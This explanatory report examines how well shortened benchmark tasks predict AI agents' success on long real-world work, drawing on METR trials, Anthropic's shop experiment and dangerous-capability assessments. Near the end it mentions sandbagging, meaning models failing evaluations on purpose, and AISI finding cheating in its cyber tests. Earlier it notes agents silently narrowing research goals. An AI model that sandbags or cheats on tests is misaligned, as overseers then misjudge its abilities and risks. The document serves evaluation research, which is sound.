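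The gap at 80% has another likely cause. Some requests fail whatever their length, because the researcher left out something essential or the cluster was down. Suppose 15% of requests are like this. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the rest. On a log-logistic curve with β equal to 1, that cuts the 80% horizon from a quarter of the agent's underlying 50% horizon to a sixteenth. The 50% horizon shrinks by only 30%. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but the right adjustment depends on how many requests would have failed at any length. He reports that this uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much.

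Definitions of success differ too. METR's instructions contain what the agent needs, but in real work a researcher may remember a requirement halfway through and type it in. The task then no longer counts as autonomous, even if the agent did nothing wrong. An agent that finishes 60% of its tasks, half of them after such a message, would get credit for 30%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That is a share of all the work, including work that nobody delegated, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

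Other errors make the companies' figures too high. TechRadar notes that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, and a classifier may miss these when it judges the session. METR found the same problem with automatic tests. In August 2025 it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects, and the agent's code passed the tests on 38% of them. None of the passing solutions that METR reviewed by hand could be merged without changes. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests of a standard software benchmark. An agent's success rate can therefore fall by half or more when a person judges its work.

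The researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that changes in these choices may explain part of the rise since March. The effect could be large. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring, at 79% success, and the rest were serving code, at 25%, the average would be 36%. With two fifths monitoring, it would be 47% without any agent having improved. OpenAI found a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs in its September report. It also found researchers delegating longer and higher-level work, which would lower the average. Outside the company, The Next Web (2026) reports, requests to OpenAI's coding agent for tasks of eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, while the number of users rose fivefold. These requests are weak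 evidence of how often the agent finishes such tasks.

Differences in harness probably matter less. METR tested the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex on its own suite in February 2026, and neither did measurably better than METR's standard harnesses. But a company's internal systems have permissions, queues and outages that no test suite contains, and dealing with them is part of the job.

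Naam is right that agents do much less in real work than their test horizons suggest. But his ratios of 33 and 41 are a poor measure of how far the tests exaggerate, because they combine a predicted horizon, two different measures of human time, and an 80% threshold that a few requests with no chance of success can shift fourfold. His claim that the gap is widening holds up better. By the rough curves above, the 50% horizon in real work grew about 2.6-fold between March and October, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have meant growth of about 3.8-fold. The 80% horizon barely grew. This would be expected if agents were getting better at long tasks while unclear requests and broken tools kept causing failures on short ones.

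### METR's trials with experienced developers

Company records lack a comparison group, so they can't show whether the agents helped. METR's randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), had one. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, averaging about two hours each. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The tools were mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

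The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour at the time, but a horizon leaves out the time a person spends explaining the task, reading the result and repairing it. The developers in METR's trial also knew their projects so well that there was less work for the AI to save. The trial is also a reason to be careful with people's impressions. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would prefer the company's latest internal model to a mid-career engineer working with a 2024 model. They may well be right, but METR's developers were also sure, and their estimate of the time AI saved them was wrong by about 40 percentage points.

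METR began a larger follow-up with newer tools in August 2025. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI reduced the time tasks took by 18%, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For 47 new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw estimates.

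The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and doesn't change the rest, it saves a quarter of the total time. But if the developer withholds all the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure no savings.

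Time per task also became hard to define. A developer who runs four agents for an hour and finishes four tasks has spent either an hour or fifteen minutes on each, depending on how the time is counted. Running several agents at once is now common. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers run at least four at once at their daily peak, on average. METR considers this kind of trial unreliable for now. One alternative it has explored is automated analysis of agents' transcripts, but that would have the same weaknesses as OpenAI's classifier and would again leave METR without a comparison group.

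### A shop and two research projects

The tasks in these records last hours. To see what happens over days or weeks, researchers have given agents whole undertakings.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office's messaging system, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, did the physical work. It found suppliers for unusual requests without much trouble, but it lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

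Most of the agent's mistakes would have shown up in an afternoon. It sold below cost, and it turned down an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. Other failures took longer to appear. Customers talked it into giving out discount codes, and an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. This is similar to the reviewer's correction in the invoice example. A test that ended with the agent's announcement would have recorded a successful adaptation.

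Around the end of March, the agent also described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropic could not explain why this happened or why the agent recovered. One month of observation is too short to show whether such episodes might happen once a month or once a year.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had newer models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and a second agent as its manager. It largely stopped losing money, though staff still talked the agents into bad ideas. Anthropic gave more credit to stricter procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making a promise, than to the manager. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much the newer models contributed.

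AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more recent test of agents on research. The researchers asked the people who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave those questions to leading agents, along with thousands of dollars of credit and six days. The agents produced a paper for each project, and reviewers rejected both. The agents dropped the ambitious part of each project on the first day and never really changed their approach afterwards.

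An evaluator watching only the first day might have taken this narrowing for sensible planning, since researchers often begin that way. It became a failure only because the agents had five more days to return to the harder question and did not. The agents in the ByteDance study kept improving for hours, but they had a judge's scores to guide them. Research questions don't come with scores, so an agent has to notice for itself that its plan is too modest. This evidence comes from only two projects, and the agents might do better on others.

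### Novices in a laboratory

The same kind of gap appears outside software. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) consists of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, each of which takes minutes to answer. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. From these scores alone, one might expect a beginner using such a model to do well in a laboratory.

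Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested that expectation in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a set of biology tasks over eight weeks, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. In the group with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the other group.

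This result is disappointing for the models, but it is a weak test of whether they help. By the formula for comparing two pass rates, a trial with 77 people in each group could reliably detect an improvement from 6.6% only if the rate rose to about 22%. Active Site would have needed about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling. The intermediate results were better for the models. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis put its chance of success on a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the other group, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models probably helped modestly, though the data are also consistent with no help.

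The question test gave a model a well-posed problem, while the trial tested beginners, who had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand. The participants used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

### Jobs that happen once

None of these cases shows how reliable an agent is, because people rarely repeat a real job. The shop ran for one month with one agent. If an agent succeeds on its only attempt at a job, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on that job runs from 2.5% to 100%. Testing many tasks doesn't solve this without repeated runs of each task. OpenAI's 46% could mean that agents always finish the same tasks, about half of the two-to-four-hour ones, or that they have a roughly even chance on every one. In the first case a researcher would benefit from learning which tasks to delegate, and in the second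 from running the agent again.

People also step in to correct agents, so evaluators can't see whether the agents would have recovered on their own. Suppose that out of 100 delegated tasks, an agent finishes 40 alone, finishes 30 more after a researcher corrects it, and fails the other 30. Its success rate without help could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, since it might have caught some of those mistakes itself. People tend to intervene when the work looks worst, so the tasks they leave alone are not a representative sample.

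## How to check that a shortened task still measures the same ability

A real job usually happens only once. An evaluator who builds a copy of it, however, can run the copy many times, in full and in a shortened version, and see whether both lead to the same conclusion. The procedure has six parts:

1. Name the behaviours that the full task requires.
2. Read transcripts, the records of what an agent did, to see whether the short version calls for those behaviours.
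3. Run both versions on the same agents.
4. Compare success at several lengths, with repeated runs at each.
5. Introduce an error or a change and watch whether the agent recovers.
6. Compare the agents with people.

Naming behaviours and reading transcripts cost little, and they can rule out a bad short version before the evaluator pays for full runs.

### Lessons from short questionnaires

Psychologists were shortening questionnaires long before AI evaluators began shortening tasks, because people often abandon long questionnaires or answer the later questions carelessly. Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000) reviewed these attempts in *On the sins of short-form development* and found that researchers too readily assumed that a short form was as valid as the long one, meaning that it measured what it was supposed to measure equally well. They accepted the use of short forms but wanted researchers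 to show the validity of each one separately and to a high standard.

*Development of the Spence Children's Anxiety Scale* (Ahlen, Vigerland and Ghaderi, 2017) lists the nine procedures that Smith and colleagues recommend for shortening a test. These include weighing the time saved against the validity lost, keeping as much of the original content as possible, and giving the short form on its own to new people. Researchers should then check how consistent the scores are, how closely they agree with scores on the long form, and whether both forms sort people into the same categories.

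Ahlen and colleagues used the answers of 750 children to cut a 44-question anxiety questionnaire to 19 questions, then gave only those 19 to 371 other children. The short form identified anxious children as well as the long one did, but this comparison used children who had answered the full questionnaire. The study therefore did not test how well the 19 questions identify anxious children when given alone.

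The correlation between a short test and the full test can overstate how well they agree, because the full test includes the short test's questions. *Psychometric evaluation of the problematic internet use questionnaire in Chinese emerging adults* (Fung, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared an 18-question survey with a nine-question version of it. The correlation was 0.92, but it fell to 0.70 when the nine questions were compared with only the other nine. An evaluator makes the same mistake by comparing the score on the first ten invoices of each 400-invoice run with the score on the whole run.

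*Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction* raises an objection to requiring a separate test of the short form. Fatigue and lost motivation distort a long questionnaire more than a short one, so a short form should do no worse alone than it did inside the long form. That is reasonable for questionnaires, where fatigue is a nuisance. But an agent's performance late in a long task is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, so the effect of length is a reason to run both versions.

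### Listing what the full task requires

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the psychologists' categories to tests of AI agents. A test has content validity if it covers the whole ability instead of only the part that is easy to measure. It has criterion validity if its scores correlate with an outside measure of the ability, which for a shortened task is performance on the full task. An evaluator can examine content validity before running any agent, by listing what the full task requires and where. For the invoice job, the list might begin like this:

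| Behaviour | First needed | Tested by the first ten invoices? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter an invoice correctly | Invoice 1 | Yes |
| Apply a standing rule | First invoice above the signature limit | Perhaps |
| Apply the reviewer's correction | Invoice 101 | No |
| Notice the supplier's new format | About invoice 150 | No |
| Still apply the correction hundreds of invoices later | About invoice 390 | No |

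Someone who does the job should write or check the list, because a task has to exercise the workflow the profession actually uses (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). For example, a clerk might add that suppliers sometimes send the same invoice twice, months apart.

If the short version leaves out a behaviour, the evaluator has to make that behaviour occur earlier, run the task long enough to reach it, or exclude it from the conclusion.

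An agent can also pass a shortened task without having the ability. For example, an agent that cannot keep track of corrections can still pass the ten-invoice test, because nobody corrects it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls this a failure of task validity, which requires that an agent succeed at a task if and only if it has the target ability.

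### Whether the agent reached the point that matters

Even when a version of a task includes the right behaviour, an agent may fail before reaching it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with hacking tasks on small simulated networks. The main task was meant to test whether an agent could retain information and use it later. The agent had to find a randomly generated value, carry out 2, 8 or 20 intermediate actions, and then use the value to obtain the final result. The researchers recorded when each agent reached a set of checkpoints. Trying the right command did not count as reaching a checkpoint unless the evidence for it appeared in the transcript.

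Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, completed 5 of 15 runs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15. Flash found the value in only six runs, and it completed five of those. In the other nine it had no value to reuse, so nine of its ten failures provide no evidence about its ability to reuse information.

Six is a small sample, so five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. Small samples can also create spurious differences between versions of a task. Flash found the value in one of five runs with 2 intermediate actions, one of five with 8, and four of five with 20. The three versions differ only after the agent has found the value, so the higher rate in the longest version is presumably due to chance.

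In several transcripts, Flash kept trying to log in to one machine through SSH, a remote-login service, instead of looking through the web services that would have led it to the value. To test whether this was why it missed the value, the researchers made 92 new instances of the eight-action version and ran each one three times. They gave Flash either a hint about which services used which protocol, an uninformative message of the same length, or no message.

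After software faults, 87 pairs of runs remained for comparing the hint with the empty message. Flash found the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% with the empty message. The two runs had different outcomes in 32 pairs, and the run with the hint succeeded in 29 of those. If the hint made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a million.

When the researchers repeated the same experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the effect reversed. That model found the value in 98.9% of runs with the empty message but only 79.1% with the hint. It also often failed after finding the value, which Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never did. The table shows runs with the empty message, except for the middle row, which pools all three conditions.

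| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Completed the task after finding it | 97.6% | 36.1% |
| Completed the whole task | 64.4% | 44.0% |

Testing only the first part of this task would put the newer model far ahead, while giving the agents the value and testing only the rest would probably put the older model far ahead. On the whole task, the older model leads by about 20 percentage points. Shao and colleagues could not determine why the newer model failed later, and their results come from artificial tasks, but they show how much a ranking can depend on which part of a task the evaluator keeps.

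For the invoice job, the evaluator could record whether the agent opened an invoice in the new format and whether it received the reviewer's correction. Three figures are then worth reporting: the share of runs that succeed, the share that reach the point being tested, and the share of those that go on to succeed. The last figure can overstate the agent's ability, because the runs that get that far may have had easier invoices.

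Transcripts revealed other problems in two more of Shao and colleagues' tasks. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in four of five short runs and two of five long ones. The drop does not appear to come from forgetting. The long version also required the agent to find an extra route through the network, and three runs failed at that step. The two that got past it both reused the earlier information correctly. Another task was meant to test whether agents would keep retrying after an unclear result. The comparison depended on a second unclear result, but none of the 20 runs produced one because the agents switched strategy after the first.

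Sometimes an agent fails because the task is broken. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* attributes seven recorded failures (4.7%) to broken tasks, including web tasks that depended on dead search engines. It recommends replaying a sample of tasks before release to confirm they are solvable. Shortening a task can also break it. For example, if invoice 7 refers to an order that appears only in the part the evaluator cut, the agent cannot process the invoice correctly.

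### Running both versions on the same agents

The short and full versions need the same harness as well as the same model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of how much a change of harness can matter. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another in a standard harness. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. Adding one search tool reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If an evaluator runs ten invoices in a simple harness and all 400 in one with memory and summaries, any difference in results may be due to the harness rather than the length.

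The two versions should also have matching budgets. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting tokens, time, tool use, checking and retries for both. If the full job has a limit of four hours, the proportional limit for ten invoices is six minutes, and an agent given an hour for them could check every entry several times. A proportional limit is not always fair, because the agent has to read the instructions once however long the job is. Peng and colleagues suggest trying more than one way of matching budgets where possible.

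Differences in scoring can create or hide a gap between results on the short and full versions of a task. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a judge disagreed with the automatic scorer on 1.4% of runs when people had written the scoring tests for the task, and on 32.4% when the tests came from the original software project. An evaluator who scores the short version with tests written for the task and the full version with tests from the original project could mistake scoring errors for an effect of length.

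An evaluation needs an explicit rule for how to count runs that crash. Khanal and colleagues found that three models had used up their free daily quotas after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated the models' average success rates. They recommend reporting the share of planned runs that finished without a technical fault. Shao and colleagues recalculated their result twice, first assuming that every crashed run would have reached the checkpoint and then assuming that none would, and the conclusion held both times.

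The evaluator should also write down the forecast for the full task before running it, as Peng and colleagues advise. An evaluator who already knows that an agent completes 6% of full jobs can easily find an assumption that would have predicted 6%.

### Preserving the order of agents or their scores

With results from several agents, the evaluator can check whether the short version ranks them in the same order as the full task and whether it predicts their full-task scores. For example, the steady agents complete 98% and 99.5% of ten-invoice runs but 45% and 82% of full jobs, so the short test ranks them correctly but its scores are much higher than their full-job scores. The ranking is enough for choosing an agent, but a firm deciding how many clerks to keep for checking needs the full-job scores.

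*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied this distinction for test suites with fewer tasks, using data from eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. The method keeps only tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish between agents. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark.

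Ndzomga tested several selection methods on agents whose results had not been used to choose the tasks. In some tests these agents used a familiar harness, and in others an unfamiliar one. With the best method for each benchmark, the average rank correlation with the full suite (1 means the same order) was between 0.90 and 0.96 in all five settings. With an unfamiliar harness, about nine in ten pairs of agents were still in the right order. Score predictions were much less stable. Their R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score, fell from 0.90 in the easiest setting to 0.65 with an unfamiliar harness and 0.54 under random splits of the agents.

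Keeping the tasks of medium difficulty was the most reliable method, but it requires enough of them, and one benchmark, SciCode, had only four out of 65. Random selection did well on average, but an unlucky draw could produce a rank correlation as low as 0.54. Ndzomga advises against any such reduction when an evaluator wants to make claims about absolute ability.

Ndzomga kept each selected task whole, so this is not evidence that shorter tasks preserve rankings. An agent that loses track of its goal after two hours could still do so in the selected tasks, but not if every task were cut to its first ten minutes. The rule for choosing tasks, which keeps those with success rates from 30% to 70%, would also reject most of the shortened ones. Ten-invoice runs have success rates of 98% or more, compared with 45% for the steady agent on the full job.

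The rank correlations are also somewhat inflated, as Fung and colleagues' first figure was, because the tasks Ndzomga kept are part of the full suite that they predict. On Terminal-Bench, 39 of the 89 tasks remained. If agents' results on different tasks were unrelated and equally variable, scores on those 39 would still have a correlation of about 0.66 with scores on all 89. The observed correlation of 0.98 is far higher, so the overlap alone does not explain it. But a shortened task does not share whole tasks with the full version, so its correlation would not get a comparable boost.

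Ndzomga argues that rankings are safer than scores because a distortion that stretches or shifts every score in the same way leaves the order intact. But shortening a task may distort scores unevenly. For example, removing the reviewer from a test helps an agent that ignores corrections more than one that follows them. Khanal and colleagues also found that models' rankings changed as tasks got longer.

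### Several lengths and repeated runs

Evaluators usually test a task at several lengths to see how success falls as the task grows. Suppose an evaluator runs two agents on the invoice job, many times each at 10, 40 and 100 invoices, and compares the results with the forecast for independent steps at 99.8% accuracy. One agent keeps that accuracy throughout. The other, described earlier, has an error rate that rises to 1% when the new format arrives after invoice 150.

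| Invoices | Forecast from independent steps | Steady agent | Agent that mishandles the new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 40 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 100 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 400 | 45% | 45% | 6% |

Both agents match the forecast at the three shorter lengths. An evaluator who tested only those lengths would report that the short versions had passed the check, and would overestimate the second agent's success on the full job more than sevenfold. Each short run is the beginning of the full job, so the prefix assumption holds exactly, but a prefix contains no information about a change that comes after it. Forecasts of later scores from the first hours of a run have the same weakness.

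The evaluator therefore needs some full-length runs, but does not need many to catch a failure this large. If the evaluator makes ten full runs and treats one success or none as a warning, the steady agent would trigger the warning about 2% of the time, and the other agent about 88% of the time.

Scoring each invoice separately would take fewer runs than scoring each run as pass or fail. Over the last 250 invoices, the steady agent makes half a mistake per run on average and the other makes two and a half. Across five full runs, the chance of seven or more mistakes in total on those invoices is under 2% for the steady agent and over 95% for the other. The evaluator could also see that the mistakes begin with the new format.

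The list of behaviours helps the evaluator choose which lengths to test. The intermediate lengths above are all too short to reach the first change. If the evaluator had run 200 invoices instead of 40, the steady agent would have completed 67% of the runs and the other agent 45%, a clear warning at half the length of the full job. But this works only for changes the evaluator knows about, and a full run may reveal others.

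A few full runs cannot detect a moderate shortfall. If the short runs predict a 45% success rate and the true rate is 35%, the evaluator would need about 190 full runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If ten full runs roughly match the prediction, the evaluator can report only that they showed no sign of a collapse in performance.

### Introducing an error or a change

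When the evaluator knows which change matters, moving it earlier in the task makes it easier to test. If the new format arrives at invoice 11 of a 40-invoice run, the steady agent still completes 92% of runs, while the agent that mishandles the new format completes 73%. Telling them apart takes about 55 runs per agent, or 2,200 invoices each. That is slightly more than the 2,000 invoices in five full runs, so the main advantage is that the shorter runs can be done in parallel and are easier to read.

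Moving the format change earlier also alters what the task tests. After 150 invoices in the old format, an agent may have written a script for that format, or its context may be full of the old layout. An agent that adapts at invoice 11 might therefore not adapt at invoice 151. Failing the early version is evidence that an agent cannot handle the new format, but passing it is weaker evidence that the agent will handle the change late in the job.

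Errors in an agent's earlier work can also make its later work worse. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's history and found that later accuracy fell. For the invoice job, the evaluator could enter the third invoice incorrectly, start the agent at the fourth, and record whether it notices the mistake, repairs it or copies it. The evaluator should also check whether the agent follows the reviewer's correction right after it arrives and again after many unrelated invoices. An agent that applies the correction at once may later drop it, as Anthropic's shopkeeper did when it went back to offering staff discounts after saying it would stop.

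The evaluator should run the same invoices without the planted change and, where the change comes as a message, with an uninformative message of the same length. Without such a message, Shao and colleagues could not have separated the effect of their hint from the effect of interrupting the agent. A planted change can also be too easy to distinguish between agents. In their test of recovery from a blocked strategy, both Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in all 30 runs.

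Short runs can also reproduce some of the conditions an agent faces late in a long task. Peng and colleagues propose having an agent do the same simple operations with its full history, with a history that the harness periodically compresses, and from a clean start. They cite the software benchmark SWE-Marathon, where none of the 71 runs that used compression passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression might have caused those failures, or it might happen more often in runs that are already going badly. Forcing compression at a fixed point in randomly chosen runs would distinguish between these explanations.

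### Comparing with people

Having people attempt both the full and shortened versions helps show whether a task is fair. If experienced clerks fail the ten-invoice version, its instructions are probably incomplete. Peng and colleagues cite WebArena, a test of work on websites, where people succeeded on 78% of tasks and the best agent in the original study on 14%. On OSWorld, which tests use of a desktop computer, the figures were 72% and 12%. Newer agents do much better, but the human scores still show that 100% is not a realistic standard for these tests.

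A human comparison also helps interpret a fall in success. If clerks complete 97% of ten-invoice runs and 45% of full jobs without a mistake, an agent with similar figures has no special weakness over long work. If clerks still complete 90% of full jobs, the agent does have such a weakness. A firm has no reason to replace its clerks with an agent that beats them on the short version but loses to them on the full one. RE-Bench found a similar reversal, with agents beating human experts on small time budgets and losing to them on large ones.

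The time people spend on each part of a task can reveal distortions that the agent's results do not. A clerk who needs 30 minutes to learn the rules and three minutes per invoice spends half of a ten-invoice test learning, but only about 2% of the full job. The short test largely measures how quickly someone can understand instructions.

Paying people to attempt the tasks is expensive, though. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and including half an hour to learn the rules, an attempt at the full invoice job costs just over $1,000 and an attempt at the ten-invoice version costs $50. Three full attempts are too few to establish a success rate, but they can show whether the job is possible as written and where good clerks make mistakes.

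### A sensible mix of runs

Short runs are best for estimating the error rate under ordinary conditions, comparing agents cheaply and testing planted changes. Full runs are useful for checking whether the short ones missed something. For the invoice job, an evaluator could give each agent 400 short runs of ten different invoices and ten runs of the whole job, so that each set covers 4,000 invoices. At an error rate of 0.2%, the short runs would produce about eight mistakes, which is enough for only a rough forecast of the full job. A typical error in the estimated rate would move the forecast success rate from 45% to anywhere between 34% and 59%. Ten full runs are a reasonable number for checking a forecast this rough.

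Where full runs rarely succeed, the evaluator needs to give partial credit. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the best model passed 28.3% of tasks and the average across models was 6.4%. An agent with a 6.4% chance of passing a task would fail all ten of its runs about half the time. The benchmark therefore scores many small parts of each task, which shows how far an agent got even when it failed. These scores have to come from the full run, because testing each part separately would bring back the problem that full runs are meant to detect.

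For smaller suites, Ndzomga recommends testing the first five to ten agents on every task, using the reduced suite for routine comparisons, and returning to the full suite occasionally or when ability jumps. For the seven benchmarks with usable cost figures, testing one agent on every task costs about $800, and the reduced suites save a little over half of that. This advice is a starting point for shortened tasks, but they need more caution because an agent can differ from its predecessors in the part that the short version leaves out. When two agents score similarly and the choice between them matters, both should do full runs.

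New models are the strongest reason to repeat the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the task almost every time it found the value, so a shortened test of the search alone would have been a good substitute for the whole task. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same test would have predicted success in about 99% of runs, but the model completed the task in 44%.

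## What shortened tasks can show in assessments of dangerous capabilities

If a test of an invoice agent is misleading, the firm pays for some corrections, but a misleading test of a dangerous ability may lead a developer to release a model without the precautions it needs. Many AI developers have published safety frameworks that name thresholds of dangerous ability and the precautions the company will have in place when a model reaches them.

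OpenAI calls its highest threshold for cyber attack Critical. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, from start to finish, knowing only the goal. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

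Both definitions describe long, unpredictable work without mentioning a test score, so the companies and outside evaluators such as METR and AISI have to infer from tests whether a model can do that work.

### What a pass or a failure shows

Suppose evaluators want to know whether an agent can take over a company's network, and they give it a short test that asks it to find a flaw in one program. If a takeover requires that skill, failing the test is evidence that the agent can't take over the network. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because the agent may still lose track of the task on the 20th step of a real attack.

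Failing a shortened task can be much stronger evidence than passing it. As a made-up example, suppose evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model can do the full task. A model that can do it passes the short test 98% of the time, and a model that can't passes 60% of the time. If the new model fails, the probability that it can do the full task drops to about 1%. If it passes, the probability rises only to 29%.

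The short test becomes uninformative as models improve. Once models that can't do the full task pass the short test 95% of the time, a pass leaves the probability that a model can do the full task at 20.5%, almost unchanged. Evaluators call such a test saturated.

An agent can also fail for reasons other than inability. It may not need the skill, since a network usually has several ways in. It may have run out of tokens, in which case the failure shows little unless the evaluator raises the budget until the score stops improving. It may also have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has run an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting this.

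The number of attempts matters too. An agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average will fail 20 attempts in a row 36% of the time. That success rate is useless for the invoice job, but an attacker may need only one success.

Passes also need checking, because a model that gets the answer by cheating hasn't shown that it can do even the short task. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability.

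### Which cuts overstate ability

The cuts that make a test cheaper or safer push the result in different directions:

| Change to the full task | Usual error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer repetitions | Overstates ability | The agent has fewer chances to make a mistake |
| Correct earlier work supplied | Overstates | The agent doesn't have to live with its own errors |
| Complete, tidy instructions | Overstates | Someone else has worked out what to do |
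| No defenders or other opponents | Overstates | Nobody reacts to what the agent does |
| Small budget | Understates | The agent stops before it has tried enough |
| Missing tools, such as internet access | Understates | A real user would have them |
| No feedback where the real job has it | Understates | The agent can't correct itself |
| Only one accepted route | Understates | Other solutions count as failures |

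An evaluator can use these errors deliberately. If a model fails a test that is easier than the real task in every respect, there are good grounds for saying that it can't do the real task. If it passes a test that is harder in every respect, it has the ability. Passing an easier test or failing a harder one is poor evidence. Many tests are easier in some respects and harder in others. In a hacking test, for example, the absence of defenders makes the task easier and a small token budget makes it harder, and the score alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

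### When automated tests no longer rule a threshold out

By November 2025, Anthropic's tests of AI research ability had little room left to measure improvement. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document of test results published with the model) described all of them as close to saturation, according to a thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. The thread's author complained that the card gave very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research. Heavy users of the model felt they worked faster with it, by a median factor of two and a mean factor of over three, according to the card.

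As the tests saturated, risk assessments had to rely more on staff impressions and company records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and the difficulty of answering them accurately. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

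A staff survey has one advantage over a short test, because staff see the model do the whole job, including the parts that nobody knows how to score. But their answers seem to depend on what they expect. When METR (2026) surveyed people about the value of AI in their own work, its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they had its earlier trial in mind, in which developers badly overestimated how much time AI had saved them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should ideally run such surveys, and that Anthropic could reasonably leave them out of system cards if it doesn't think they show much.

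Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October 2026, Anthropic employees answering informal polls estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. The arithmetic supports that point. If a model makes a researcher 12 times faster at half of the work and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 54% as long, a speedup of only about 1.8 times.

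Anthropic's system cards have since begun to estimate how much faster the company's models are improving. The Claude Opus 5.5 card puts the pace at 1.5 times the earlier rate or more, according to the newsletter thezvi, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7 times, according to Infobae. These estimates bear directly on Anthropic's threshold, but they still depend on test scores, because the company needs some measure of how much better each model is.

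### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

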